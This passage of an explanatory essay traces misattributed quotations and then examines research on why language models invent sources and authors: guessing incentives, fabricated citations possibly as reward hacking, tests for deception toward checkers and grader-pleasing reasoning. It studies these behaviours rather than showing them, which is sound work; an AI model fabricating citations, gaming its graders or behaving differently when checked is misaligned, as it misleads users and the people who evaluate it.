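An item from 1906 came to light later. Open Culture's *The (Urban) Legend of Ernest Hemingway’s Six-Word Story* (2015) gives its heading, "Terse Tales of the Town", and Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Baby shoes* places it in a newspaper from Ironwood, Michigan. Sorted by date, the main texts are these:

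| Date | Words | Where they appear |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | A $50 baby carriage, "never used" | An ordinary advertisement in the *Pittsburg Dispatch* |
| 1906 | "For sale, baby carriage; never been used. Apply at this office." | The Ironwood newspaper |
| 1910 | "Baby's hand made trousseau and baby's bed for sale. Never been used." | A *Spokane Press* article about the mother's grief |
| 1917 | "Little Shoes, Never Worn" | William R. Kane's suggested title for a story, in *The Editor* |
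| 1921 | "Baby carriage for sale, never used" | Roy K. Moulton's column, where "Jerry" suggests it as a film plot |
| 1921 | "For Sale, a baby carriage; never used" | *Life*, which wants a one-act play as poignant |
| 1927 | The carriage advertisement again | A comic strip that calls it the greatest short story in the world |
| 1989 | "For sale. Baby shoes. Never worn." | John De Groot's play *Papa*, spoken by the character Hemingway |
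| 1991 | The baby-shoes version | Peter Miller's guide for writers, as a true anecdote |

The earliest known appearance depends on what the person wants to date. Advertisements for unused baby carriages go back to at least 1883, in the *St. Louis Globe-Democrat*, but they were not written as fiction. The heading on the 1906 item suggests that an editor already saw a story in it, and the Spokane article makes the story explicit. Among these texts, the complete six words first appear in 1989, when a playwright attributed them to Hemingway. The version about shoes may therefore have been linked to Hemingway from the start, whereas other people had been telling Churchill's joke for fifty years before it was attributed to him.

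Miller's account could give the legend an earlier date. He wrote that a newspaper syndicator had told him the story in about 1974, fifteen years before the play. But the only evidence for that conversation is a book from 1991, and a tracer dates a claim from the text that contains it. The *Arkansas Democrat-Gazette* column also notes that Miller first set the bet at Luchow's restaurant and moved it to the Algonquin in later editions, and Snopes' *Baby shoes* quotes a version that mentions the Algonquin's "famous 'round table'".

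Hemingway could still have made the bet. De Groot defended his play in *Playbill* by saying that its events came from Hemingway or people who knew him, but added that nobody would ever know whether they had happened. If Hemingway did write the six words, he was reworking an idea that newspapers had been printing since he was a small child.

Even summaries of O'Toole's work need checking. According to a library record, O'Toole (2017) traces versions of the story back to 1910 in *Concoctions*, his book chapter on it. Yagoda's review of the same book gives 1906. Yagoda is probably right, since Open Culture had already reported the 1906 item two years before the book came out, but checking the book itself would settle it.

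### What a failed search shows

How much a failed search counts against a source depends partly on which texts the archive holds. Many people credit Abraham Lincoln with saying that you can't fool all the people all the time. According to History News Network's *You Can Fool All the People*, the earliest evidence historians had of the saying before 2005 was a 1901 collection of Lincoln anecdotes. In 2005 the article's author searched several databases and found it in the *New York Times* of 26 August 1887. O'Toole, who had access to more databases, later found it in a newspaper of September 1885.

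A search may also miss the right page when an archive holds it, because software has to turn each page image into text and it misreads old newsprint. In the 2023 online text of the Negaunee Iron Herald, a weekly from the same part of Michigan as the Ironwood paper, "street" appears as "atreot" and "arrive" as "arrlye". The date line reads "MARCH 2H, I'lllfi", apparently for a day in March 1906.

Small error rates add up over a phrase. Suppose that the software reads each word correctly 95 per cent of the time, and that its errors are independent. It will then get all six words of a phrase right with probability

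0.95<sup>6</sup> ≈ 74 per cent,

so an exact search misses about one printing in four. At 90 per cent accuracy per word it misses almost half, while a search for only two of the words still finds 81 per cent. The price of the shorter phrase is a longer list of irrelevant hits. Reprints help as well. With 95 per cent accuracy, the chance that a six-word search misses three separate printings is about 2 per cent.

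Quotations are harder to trace when they have been translated. Lighter (2013), in *Quote*, reproduces O'Toole's trace of the Lincoln saying, which includes a French precursor from 1684. In a defence of Christianity, Jacques Abbadie wrote that people may deceive some men, or all men in certain places and times, but not all men in all places and ages. A search for English words won't find that passage, and a search in modern French may fail too, because Abbadie's book spells "temps" as "tems". A translator can also be credited with the original author's words. Brewton, in *Friedrich Schiller Morphs into Samuel Taylor Coleridge*, found websites that credit Coleridge with a line from a Schiller play that Coleridge had translated.

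Some remarks were not written down at the time. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, supposedly named "Events, dear boy" as what a politician should fear. The *Spectator* columnist Dot Wordsworth reports that nobody has found a definite source or knows when he said it or to whom. If he said it over dinner and nobody wrote it down, even a complete archive of that year's print would not contain it.

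A search can rule out a source when the body of work is small enough to check in full. A passage about how reorganising a team creates "the illusion of progress" circulated for years under the name of the Roman satirist Petronius. So little of his writing survives that Oxford's editors could easily establish that the passage was not in it, but this did not identify the author. Years later somebody traced the passage to a story about the war in Burma that Charlton Ogburn Jr. published in *Harper's* in 1957.

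### A letter that changed the credited author

As of 2013, the oldest known text of the saying attributed to Lincoln did not mention him. It was a Syracuse newspaper's report, dated 9 September 1885, of a speech by William J. Groo, a judge, to a convention of Prohibitionists, who campaigned against alcohol. The oldest known text that named Lincoln was an interview with another Prohibitionist from March 1886. From these dates, it looked as though a campaign slogan had later been credited to Lincoln.

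In February 2026 Fred Shapiro found a letter to the editor in *The Voice*, a Prohibitionist paper in New York. H. Clay Bascom dated the letter 24 August 1885, and the paper printed it on 3 September. Bascom introduced the saying with the words "Was it not Mr. Lincoln who said". The find moved the earliest known date back by only six days, but the saying is now attributed to Lincoln in its earliest known appearance.

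This did not prove that Lincoln was the author. O'Toole (2026), in *Slight Antedating of Lincoln-Attributed Quotation*, called the evidence "still weak", because Lincoln had died in 1865. Bascom was also repeating the saying, and he phrased the attribution to Lincoln as a question. In the same thread, Lighter (2026) suggested that Bascom had heard it from someone else.

Lighter also argued that if Lincoln had said something so quotable, somebody in his circle would have reported it before 1885. This is stronger than most arguments from silence because the saying spread so fast once it was in print. Two large newspaper databases show it becoming very popular in 1886, within months of Bascom's letter. The argument does assume that people would have found the line just as memorable in Lincoln's lifetime, and a remark to a handful of people could still have gone unrecorded. O'Toole also concluded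 that Lincoln "probably did not" use the saying. He speculates that a Prohibitionist had come across Abbadie's idea, or Denis Diderot's later version of it, and that others then credited Lincoln because they revered him.

### How reference works label doubt

A reference book has to summarize all this in a word or two. Don and Virginia Fehrenbacher, who compiled the remarks that people recalled hearing from Lincoln, used letter grades. They gave a "D", meaning more than average doubt about authenticity, to the claims that Lincoln used the "fool all the people" line in 1856 or 1858. People made those claims nearly half a century later.

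Wikiquote, a volunteer-edited collection, sorts quotations into sections by the evidence for them. "Quotes" is for words that an editor can source to an original speech, book, interview or film. "Attributed" is for words that editors have found only in a reputable secondary source. "Misattributed" is for words widely associated with one person but sourced to another. Many pages also have a "Disputed" section for lines whose authorship is in real doubt. Another collection of quotations is not enough to establish who originated a line, because such collections are sometimes wrong, and a website that gives only the words and a name is even weaker evidence.

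In printed dictionaries such as Oxford's and Yale's, "attributed" conventionally means that people credit someone with the words but the editor has found no text by that person, or reliable report of their speech, to confirm it. "Apocryphal" means that the editor thinks the story is probably untrue. An editor can also date an attribution without endorsing it. WorldCat's catalogue description of *The Yale book of quotations* notes that the earliest attribution of "War is hell" was to Napoleon, which is a weaker claim than that he coined it.

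When a quotation's author is unknown, an editor can leave the attribution open. Oxford's editors listed the Petronius passage under "Anonymous" until its origin was found. According to *Mark Twain Didn't Say That*, the quotation researcher Ralph Keyes listed the source of "If you love something set it free" as "Yet to be determined". Such entries encourage corrections, and readers do send them. The introduction to the *New Yale Book of Quotations*, which appeared in *Reason*, credits readers with many of the new edition's discoveries and names O'Toole as the leading contributor.

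These rules separate cases that a debunking article might lump together. The line about disapproving of what someone says but defending "to the death your right to say it" is clearly misattributed to Voltaire. Wordsworth recounts that Evelyn Beatrice Hall published the words under a pen name and confirmed in a 1939 letter that they were hers. The Lincoln saying is "attributed", with strong doubts. The six-word story is harder to classify. O'Toole found no good evidence that Hemingway wrote it, but the old carriage advertisements do not use the same six words, so they do not quite supply the other author that "misattributed" requires.

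Wikiquote asks editors who find a popular misattribution to move it to the "Misattributed" section of the same person's page instead of deleting it, and to add what they know about its origin. It stays on that page because anyone who wonders whether Voltaire said something will look under Voltaire.

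## Why does the task reward invention?

Checking an attribution takes far longer than producing one, so the person who asked often won't check it. If Wiener had not gone back to the video of the rally, he would have been as satisfied with a wrong name as with the right one.

### What a guess is worth

Suppose an assistant is 20 per cent sure of a name. It earns 1 point if the name is right, or if the name is wrong but nobody notices. It loses 1 point if somebody catches the error, and gets 0 for abstaining. The points stand for anything that leads a developer to keep a model's behaviour, such as a rater's approval, a test score or a returning customer.

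If people catch 10 per cent of errors, a guess has these possible results:

| Result | Chance | Points | Chance × points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name is right | 0.20 | +1 | +0.20 |
| The name is wrong and nobody notices | 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 | +1 | +0.72 |
| The name is wrong and somebody notices | 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08 | −1 | −0.08 |

Answering scores an average of 0.84 points, against 0 for abstaining. If people catch 90 per cent of errors, the chances of a missed error and a caught error swap, and the average falls to 0.20 + 0.08 − 0.72 = −0.44.

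To find the break-even point, let *p* be the chance that the name is right and *c* the share of errors that people catch. A guess then earns on average

*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*) − (1 − *p*)*c* = 1 − 2*c*(1 − *p*).

This is zero when *c* = 1 / [2(1 − *p*)], or 62.5 per cent for *p* = 0.20. Even an assistant with no idea of the answer gains by guessing unless people catch at least half of its errors. A harsher penalty can make up for rare checks, but if *p* = 0.20 and people catch only 10 per cent of errors, the penalty for a caught error would have to be 11.5 points before abstaining did as well as guessing.

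The model leaves out a good deal. An unnoticed error scores as high as a right answer, which may be appropriate for a hurried rater but not for someone who prints the quotation in a book. Abstention scores zero, though some users would be glad of an honest "I found none" with a list of the places searched. Hedged answers are not included. The chance of getting caught is also fixed, though in practice more readers will accept a witty line credited to Churchill than the same line credited to someone not known for wit.

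Training adjusts a model towards whatever scored well over many examples, so this sum shows which habits such scoring would favour. An assistant doesn't do the sum before it answers, and the result isn't evidence of its motives.

### Why rare facts produce errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains invention by looking at two stages of training. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and post-training turns that model into an assistant.

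One of their examples is a small source-finding task. They asked three popular models, none of which searched the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different title and year, all of them wrong, and placed the work at Carnegie Mellon, Harvard and MIT respectively.

Their explanation of the pretraining stage compares writing with sorting. Imagine a program that has to sort statements into valid ones and errors, where half the statements come from the training text and half are random errors. Any language model can do this job if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain cut-off. Kalai and colleagues prove that

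error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*.

Here |*V*| is the number of valid statements and |*E*| is the number of possible errors. For a birthday, one date is right and 364 are wrong, so the fraction is tiny. The last term, *δ*, measures one kind of miscalibration, and pretraining tends to make it small. If a model sorts valid statements from errors no better than chance, its sorting error rate is one half, and the formula puts its error rate in writing close to 1.

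A model can learn to spell because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't, so a model that hasn't seen a person's birthday in training can only guess from what birthdays usually look like. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such facts are missing from the training data by counting those that appear in it exactly once. They use an idea of Alan Turing's that if many items in a sample turn up only once, many others have probably not turned up at all. So if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors.

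A sentence from a small newsletter, like an obscure birthday, may appear only once in the training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that references to books and articles fit the theory less well. Publications are listed on web pages, in CVs and in other people's reference lists, so few of them should appear only once, yet models have often invented references. They suggest this is because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Errors in the training text can also lead to false attributions. A model trained on many copies of the poisoned-coffee joke that credit Churchill can repeat the misattribution without inventing anything.

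Invention is not inevitable. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise returned "I don't know" would never invent a source. The theorem applies to models that imitate their training text closely, and post-training can change how closely they do so.

### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

Most tests of language models award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a chance *p* of being right therefore scores *p* points on average, which is more than 0 however small *p* is. More careful checking by the examiner doesn't change this, because an error the examiner catches scores 0, the same as a blank. Kalai and colleagues compare this scoring to a school exam with no penalty for wrong answers. Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and one gave partial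 credit.

Two OpenAI models from 2025 show the effect. The researchers gave both the 4,326 factual questions of a test called SimpleQA, with these results:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

A ranking by number of right answers would put o4-mini first, although it was wrong more than three times as often as GPT-5-mini. When GPT-5-mini did answer, it was right 43 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for o4-mini.

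Kalai and colleagues then told the models that only right answers would earn credit and that they should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini now left only 1.5 per cent of the questions unanswered. Its share of right answers rose to 21.8 per cent, slightly above o4-mini's, and its share of wrong answers rose to 76.7 per cent. Going by the change in the totals, about one in eleven of the extra answers was right, so the model had mostly been abstaining where it should.

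Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to penalise wrong answers. They prove that guessing is a test-taker's best policy under the usual scoring rules, but not that test scores made any particular model guess. A developer can still release a model that abstains often, as happened with GPT-5-mini, though it ranks somewhat lower as a result.

### An experiment on fake citations

Reward hacking means that a model scores well on the measure used in training while doing worse at what the measure is supposed to represent. If raters like answers with citations but do not look them up, a model could score well by inventing citations. Naboulsi (2026) tested this idea in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, registering the hypotheses and main analyses before querying any model.

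In the study, models answered 900 questions from memory, 300 each on American federal case law, academic research and medicine. In each field, 100 questions were about well-known works, 100 were about real but rarely cited works, and 100 had no correct citation because the work did not exist.

Naboulsi first tested twelve models, all with weights that anyone can download. They came from four training stages in each of three families: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and with 70 billion, both post-trained with the Tülu 3 recipe, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. The first stage is the base model, which has had only pretraining. The second adds supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate sample answers, and the third adds preference optimisation, which trains it towards answers that were preferred over others. The fourth is the final release. Naboulsi later added three more models,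 a second post-trained version of the larger Llama and two versions of Qwen2.5-72B.

Every model answered every question under four prompt conditions:

- **Neutral:** the question alone.
- **Citation cue:** the question, with a request for at least two academic citations in standard format.
- **Permission to abstain:** the question, with an instruction to say so plainly if the model was not certain that a source existed, because uncertainty was better than a wrong citation.
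- **Length-matched:** the question, with a request for at least three substantial paragraphs and no mention of citations or sources.

The length-matched prompt tested whether length alone could explain a rise under the citation cue, since a longer answer has more room for citations.

The twelve models produced 43,200 responses containing 40,840 citations. Software looked up each citation in databases, and a language model with web search reviewed those the databases did not confirm. After a hand check found that 8 of 20 citations confirmed by the databases were fabricated, Naboulsi had the language model review most of the confirmed ones too. The figures below include that correction.

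Naboulsi counted a response as fabricated if it contained at least one fabricated citation, and as honest if it cited nothing. The main analysis did not treat unverifiable citations as fabricated, and it excluded the 355 responses that cited only unverifiable sources. A second analysis kept every response and treated unverifiable citations as fabricated, and the conclusions stayed the same. The treatment of unverifiable citations mattered most for law, where they made up 9.4 per cent of citations, compared with less than 0.2 per cent in the other two fields.

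### What post-training changed

Fabrication rose steeply in all three families, mostly at the first step after pretraining:

| Family | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Final release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 3.3% | 34.1% | 49.4% | 48.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 9.4% | 35.6% | 51.1% | 52.8% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 9.0% | 28.5% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

The study's headline figure, a rise from 4.8 to 56.7 per cent, is a statistical estimate for the questions about rarely cited works, although the abstract presents it as a rise "across the board". With all fifteen models included, the estimated rise is from 8.1 to 44.8 per cent.

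The base models look honest mainly because they seldom cited anything. Only 5.3 per cent of the OLMo base model's responses contained a citation, compared with 76.3 per cent for the final release. Among responses that contained a citation, the share with a fabrication was about 62 per cent for OLMo at the base stage and 63 per cent at the end, and 48 per cent at both stages for the 70-billion-parameter Tülu family. Only the smallest family got clearly worse, going from 44 to 65 per cent. In two of the three families, then, post-training made the models cite far more often, but responses with citations were about as likely to contain a fabrication as before.

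Naboulsi estimates that the citation cue raised fabrication in the post-trained models from 34.2 to 73.7 per cent, while the length-matched prompt raised it only to about 45 per cent. The three original base models fabricated less under the cue because they mostly stopped citing. In the Qwen base model, however, fabrication rose from 47.8 to 71.7 per cent, and Naboulsi does not know why.

The raw rates by type of question, for all twelve models together, were these:

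| Questions about | Neutral | Citation cue | Permission to abstain | Length-matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known works | 16.15% | 44.92% | 11.44% | 13.75% |
| Rarely cited works | 29.38% | 50.91% | 8.17% | 30.34% |
| No correct citation | 55.02% | 60.75% | 13.93% | 68.08% |

Permission to abstain lowered fabrication for every type of question. In Naboulsi's table, the drop from the neutral prompt was 41 points where no correct citation existed and 21 points for rarely cited works, although Naboulsi writes that it was largest for rarely cited works. Permission also cut the share of responses with any citation from 67.7 to 31.9 per cent. Among the responses that still cited something, the share with a fabrication fell from roughly 50 to 35 per cent, so the models were not dropping citations at random. The study did not combine permission to abstain with the request for two citations,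 so it cannot show which instruction the models would follow if given both.

Where no correct citation existed, the length-matched prompt, which asked only for a long and detailed answer, led to fabricated sources 68.08 per cent of the time, compared with 60.75 per cent for the citation cue. Pooling the models may explain part of this difference, since a quarter of the responses came from base models, which mostly stopped citing when asked for citations.

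### Was it reward hacking?

Naboulsi answers "possibly, but not proven". The registered prediction was that post-training would raise fabrication most for rarely cited works, but it did not. The test with twelve models was too weak to settle the matter, because it had a 73 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. With fifteen models the chance was 83 per cent, and the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction to the prediction.

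This counts against the specific prediction more than against the general idea. A model that cannot recall a work has little way to tell whether the work is obscure or does not exist, so if it tends to guess, it will probably do so in both cases.

To see what a careless rater would reward, Naboulsi built a simple scorer that judged citations only on surface features, such as their number and format, without checking whether the sources existed. It scored the final OLMo model's answers higher than the base model's 86 per cent of the time. Among pairs with equal numbers of citations, that figure fell to 51.6 per cent, close to chance, so the scorer was rewarding quantity. This shows that an unchecked reward could favour models that fabricate more, but not that the rewards used to train these models worked that way.

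The timing also fits poorly with a strict reward-hacking account, because much of the rise came with supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns by copying sample answers and no rater's reward is involved. The models may have learned at that stage that a good answer has citations, without learning to check that they are real. Naboulsi accepts that the study also cannot rule out plain obedience, in which a model gives two citations because it was told to.

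The exact percentages are uncertain. In a blind check of 150 citations, the process caught 78 per cent of the fabrications, and 78 per cent of the citations it flagged were fabricated. Naboulsi did the labelling alone. The study included no closed commercial models, so its rates are weak evidence about the leading assistants of late 2026.

### What happens inside a model before it answers

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (September 2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues looked for the point at which a model commits to answering. They studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of questions. Some had no definitive answer, and others came with a passage or documents that lacked the necessary information.

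Before a model begins its reply, it scores every possible first token. The researchers took the highest score among tokens that begin an abstention, such as the start of "I don't know", and subtracted it from the highest score among all other tokens. A positive difference indicates that the model is about to answer. The sign matched what the model did in 97.6 per cent of cases.

This difference tended to be lower for unanswerable questions in every model, so the models contained some information about whether they could answer. But it was still positive for 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions on average.

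To find the parts responsible, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each component of the network. They tuned the gates to favour answering answerable questions and abstaining on the others, then pushed all the gates towards open in one run and towards closed in another. Components whose gates stayed open when pushed towards closed promoted answering, and those whose gates stayed closed when pushed towards open promoted abstention. Together, the two groups made up a median of 5.2 per cent of components. The components that promoted answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that promoted abstention came later and were often too weak to reverse the decision.

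Moderately strengthening the abstaining components cut answers to unanswerable questions from 30 to 20 per cent, but raised abstentions on answerable questions from 32 to about 42 per cent. A small classifier that read the activity of both groups of components decided correctly whether to answer 81 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the models' own first-token scores, and reduced abstentions on answerable questions to 13 per cent. The models therefore contained information about when to abstain that their own responses did not fully reflect.

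Nguyen and colleagues call this a failure of control rather than of knowledge. In their results, however, the models declined answerable questions about as often as they answered unanswerable ones, which looks more like difficulty telling the two kinds apart than a steady push towards answering. The experiment also did not cover citations, or wrong answers to questions that have a right answer.

### Ignorance, guessing or deception

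A lack of knowledge may explain why a model cannot give the right source, but not why it gives a wrong one. Permission to abstain cut fabrication by Naboulsi's models from 55 to 14 per cent where no correct citation existed, although it gave them no new knowledge of case law or medicine.

The evidence fits better with a model that lacks the knowledge and has learned to answer anyway. That would explain the rise after pretraining and the strong effect of small changes in the prompt. It does not show whether the model learns the habit from rewards, from imitating sample answers or from obeying the user. Obeying requests for citations cannot fully explain the habit, since the length-matched prompt did not request any. That prompt did ask for detail, however, which is also an instruction.

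Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, argues that AI hallucinations arise without belief or any intent to deceive. This would count against the most serious reading, that the model knows better and misleads. Shao bases the argument on how the systems produce text and did not test it.

Naboulsi trained a classifier on the internal activity of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu model as it wrote citations. Given one fabricated and one real citation, the classifier ranked them correctly 89 per cent of the time. This does not establish deception, because a classifier can pick up a pattern that plays no part in the model's choice of words. A second classifier, trained to separate true from false statements in general, did no better than chance on the citations. Naboulsi draws no conclusion about deception, and poor handling of uncertainty explains the results of Nguyen and colleagues at least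 as well as concealment does.

Different experiments would help separate these readings. To test for ignorance, researchers could give the model the correct source. If it still named another, lack of knowledge would not be the reason for the error.

To test whether models learn to guess from their rewards, researchers could train copies of one base model that differ only in the reward for fabricating and for abstaining. If fabrication rose and fell with its reward, that would be the proof missing from Naboulsi's study. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes a similar change to the reward for models that search. A correct answer earns 1, an incorrect answer earns 0, and abstaining earns a separate value. The training also penalises irrelevant citations, because a model could otherwise earn credit by citing every document it retrieved.

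Establishing deception would take more evidence. Researchers could ask the model in a separate conversation whether a source it had cited exists, and vary whether it expected anyone to check. The evidence of deception would be stronger if the model reliably recognised its own fabrications and produced fewer of them only when it expected a check. Neither result would be enough alone, since a model that had only learned to guess might also guess less after a warning, as students do when an exam penalises wrong answers.

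A model's written reasoning could provide more direct evidence. Naboulsi cites an Anthropic experiment from August 2026 in which researchers deliberately trained a model on tasks with exploitable scoring. The researchers flagged reasoning aimed at pleasing the grader in 27 per cent of episodes. The experiment did not involve citations, but if similar reasoning appeared just before a fabricated reference, it would be hard to attribute the fabrication to ignorance.

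## Can a model name the source from memory, and does it do so unasked?

In 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions for testing language models. Some people get these questions wrong because of common false beliefs. One category covered misquotations, such as famous lines that people misremember or credit to the wrong speaker. Each question came with true answers and a reference to support them.

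A model failed if it repeated the popular error, because Lin, Hilton and Evans wanted to catch mistakes that models learn because they are common in the training text. "I don't know" counted as truthful. The best model they tested was truthful on 58 per cent of the questions, compared with 94 per cent for people, and larger models tended to do worse. Those models are long out of date, so the scores are now only of historical interest.

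### Naming the author of a quotation

TruthfulQA used questions that people often get wrong. *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (Berman, Chang and colleagues, April 2026) tested more generally how often models can name a quotation's author from memory. Its test, AttriBench, covered eleven models: OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and eight whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since.

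The quotations came from JSTET, a collection of about 500,000 quotations that other researchers described in 2018. The people quoted were 82 per cent White and 64 per cent male, and White men were also the most famous group on average. A simple comparison between groups would therefore have mixed the effects of race and gender with the effect of fame.

To separate them, Berman and colleagues measured fame by the number of Google results for an author's name, on a logarithmic scale. For each author in the group with the fewest authors, they looked for an about equally famous author in every other group. They then took the same number of quotations, at most ten, from each matched author. They ran this procedure 100 times in random order and kept the run with the best balance of size and closeness of match. The average fame of the groups was within half a per cent of one another, although individual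 matched authors typically differed by a factor of about two.

This produced two datasets. One has 7,964 quotations, divided equally among Black women, Black men, White women and White men. The other has 7,656, divided equally among Asian, Black, Latino and White authors but not matched for gender. Most of the race labels were ones that two language models agreed on, and a hand check of 200 authors found two with a wrong label for race or gender.

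Each model answered a direct prompt, which asked who wrote the quotation, and an indirect prompt, which asked for a brief summary of the context in which it was written, without mentioning an author. Both prompts limited the answer to one sentence. The models had no search, and Berman and colleagues turned off the reasoning that many models do before they answer, except in GPT-OSS-120B, which ran at its lowest reasoning setting.

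Under the direct prompt, GPT-5.1 named the right author for 26.7 per cent of the quotations in the first dataset and 22.6 per cent in the second. Claude 4.6 Sonnet did about as well. Five models stayed below 10 per cent on both datasets, and GPT-OSS-120B stayed below 2 per cent.

The average author had only about 100,000 Google results, and the balancing removed many of the best-known names, so these figures do not measure how often an assistant recognises a famous line. Accuracy rose with fame in every model, most steeply in the models that did best overall.

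### Why White men did better

In the first dataset, every model was most accurate on quotations by White men. GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet were about ten percentage points more accurate on these than on quotations by any other group. Accuracy was lowest on quotations by Black women. In the second dataset, every model except GPT-OSS-120B was most accurate on White authors, and GPT-OSS-120B got too few right for the comparison to mean much.

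Fame, at least as measured by Google results, cannot explain the gap because the groups were matched on it. Berman and colleagues also counted how often each author's name appears in Dolma, a large public collection of training text, and the two measures mostly agreed. The evidence also doesn't fit the explanation that web pages print the names of White men next to their words more often. When the researchers searched Google for the full text of 3,188 of the quotations together with the author's name, the results were similar for all four groups, and Black women had the highest average.

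Guessing may account for some of the gap. Berman and colleagues point out that a model without a stored answer may guess an author from the kind of thing that person would say. These guesses may lean towards White men, much as Churchillian drift favours people who are already famous. If so, some will be right by luck when the author is a White man, but almost none will be when the author is a Black woman. Sorting the wrong names by race and gender would test whether the guesses lean this way.

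### Wrong names and missing names

The appendix to AttriBench makes it possible to separate wrong names from missing ones, because it gives the share of answers that contained no name. The groups are the same size, so averaging their rates gives the overall rate, and subtraction gives the share of wrong names. For the first dataset the results are:

| Model and prompt | Right name | Wrong name | No name | Right, when it gave a name |
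|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, direct | 26.7% | 60.3% | 13.0% | 31% |
| GPT-5.1, indirect | 13.0% | 29.2% | 57.8% | 31% |
| Kimi-K2.5, direct | 22.5% | 66.5% | 11.0% | 25% |
| Kimi-K2.5, indirect | 16.4% | 49.2% | 34.4% | 25% |

When asked for a quotation's author, GPT-5.1 seldom abstained, and it gave a wrong name more than twice as often as the right one. GPT-OSS-120B abstained about twice as often as GPT-5.1, on 25.5 per cent of the quotations, but only about one in 44 of the names it gave was right.

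The direct prompt probably encouraged this. It instructed the model to identify the author without mentioning that "I don't know" would be an acceptable answer. In Naboulsi's experiment, giving permission to abstain sharply reduced fabricated citations, but AttriBench did not test this. The 60 per cent is best read as the error rate when the request doesn't give that permission, and many people ask this way.

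GPT-5.1 abstained more often on quotations it was less able to attribute. It gave no name for 8.9 per cent of the quotations by White men and 16.0 per cent of those by Black women. But this seven-point difference is small given that most of the names it gave were wrong.

### Are the names in the answer key right?

AttriBench marks an answer as right if it matches the author listed in JSTET. If that listing is a popular misattribution, a model is marked right for repeating the error and wrong for naming the true author, which is the reverse of TruthfulQA's scoring.

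Berman and colleagues dropped every quotation that JSTET listed under more than one author. This removes many disputed attributions, but it cannot catch an error that everybody has copied, because such a quotation is listed under only one name. They also checked 200 of the remaining quotations by hand and found two wrong attributions. They do not say what they checked them against, or how JSTET's compilers determined the authors. If the checkers relied on ordinary web pages, they would have missed any error that most websites share.

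The damage from wrong labels has a limit. Let *e* be the percentage of quotations with a wrong author in the answer key. In the worst case the model repeated every one of those errors, and its true accuracy is *e* points lower than its score. In the best case it named the real author every time and lost the credit, so its true accuracy is *e* points higher. GPT-5.1's true accuracy on the first dataset therefore lies between

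26.7 − *e* and 26.7 + *e* per cent.

The hand check found two errors in 200 labels, or 1 per cent, but with such a small sample the real rate could be as high as 3.6 per cent (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval). At that rate, GPT-5.1's accuracy would be between about 23 and 30 per cent. It could be 50 per cent only if more than 23 per cent of the labels were wrong. Bad labels are therefore unlikely to explain the low scores, unless the hand check missed a great many of them.

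Wrong labels could distort the comparison between groups more, since false attributions tend to name famous people and may not be spread evenly across the groups. Suppose that 1 per cent of all the labels are wrong and that every error is on a quotation credited to a White man. Then 4 per cent of that group's labels would be wrong, which is still less than half of the ten-point gap.

### Leaving the author out

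The indirect prompt tests whether a model gives credit without being asked. Berman and colleagues call the absence of any name "omission suppression". Unlike abstention, omission leaves the reader with an answer that looks complete and no hint that a name is missing.

GPT-5.1 named the right author about half as often under the indirect prompt as under the direct one. So for at least about 13 per cent of the quotations, it could produce the right name but usually did not give it unasked. Kimi-K2.5 correctly named fewer authors than GPT-5.1 when asked, but more of them unasked.

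The last column of the table suggests that the models were not mainly leaving out their guesses. If they had been, the names that remained should have been right more often, but the share of correct names stayed at 31 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 25 per cent for Kimi-K2.5. The software searched the answers for anything resembling an author's name, so it may have counted a few people mentioned only as context, which could hide a small improvement.

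The omission rate also varied by race and gender. GPT-5.1 gave no name for 47.1 per cent of the quotations by White men, about 60 per cent of those by White women and by Black men, and 63.9 per cent of those by Black women.

Berman and colleagues tested whether models omit an author even when given the name. They added five quotations with their authors to the indirect prompt, always including the quotation in question. GPT-5.1 now failed to give the right name only about 4 per cent of the time in the first dataset. Other models failed more often. GPT-OSS-120B failed for 15.3 per cent of the quotations by White men and 26.4 per cent of those by Black women.

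The drop from 58 to 4 per cent for GPT-5.1 suggests that it usually omitted the author because it didn't have the name readily available. But the list that supplied the names may also have prompted the model to mention them, because it put an author beside each quotation. All the models also named the right author almost every time when the prompt included the list and asked for the context, "mentioning the author if relevant".

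Berman and colleagues do not claim that a model should always volunteer a name. A one-sentence summary of context has little room for one, and giving no name is better than giving a guess that is wrong two times out of three. But without a name, the reader loses the most useful clue for checking where the words came from.

### News stories without a news outlet

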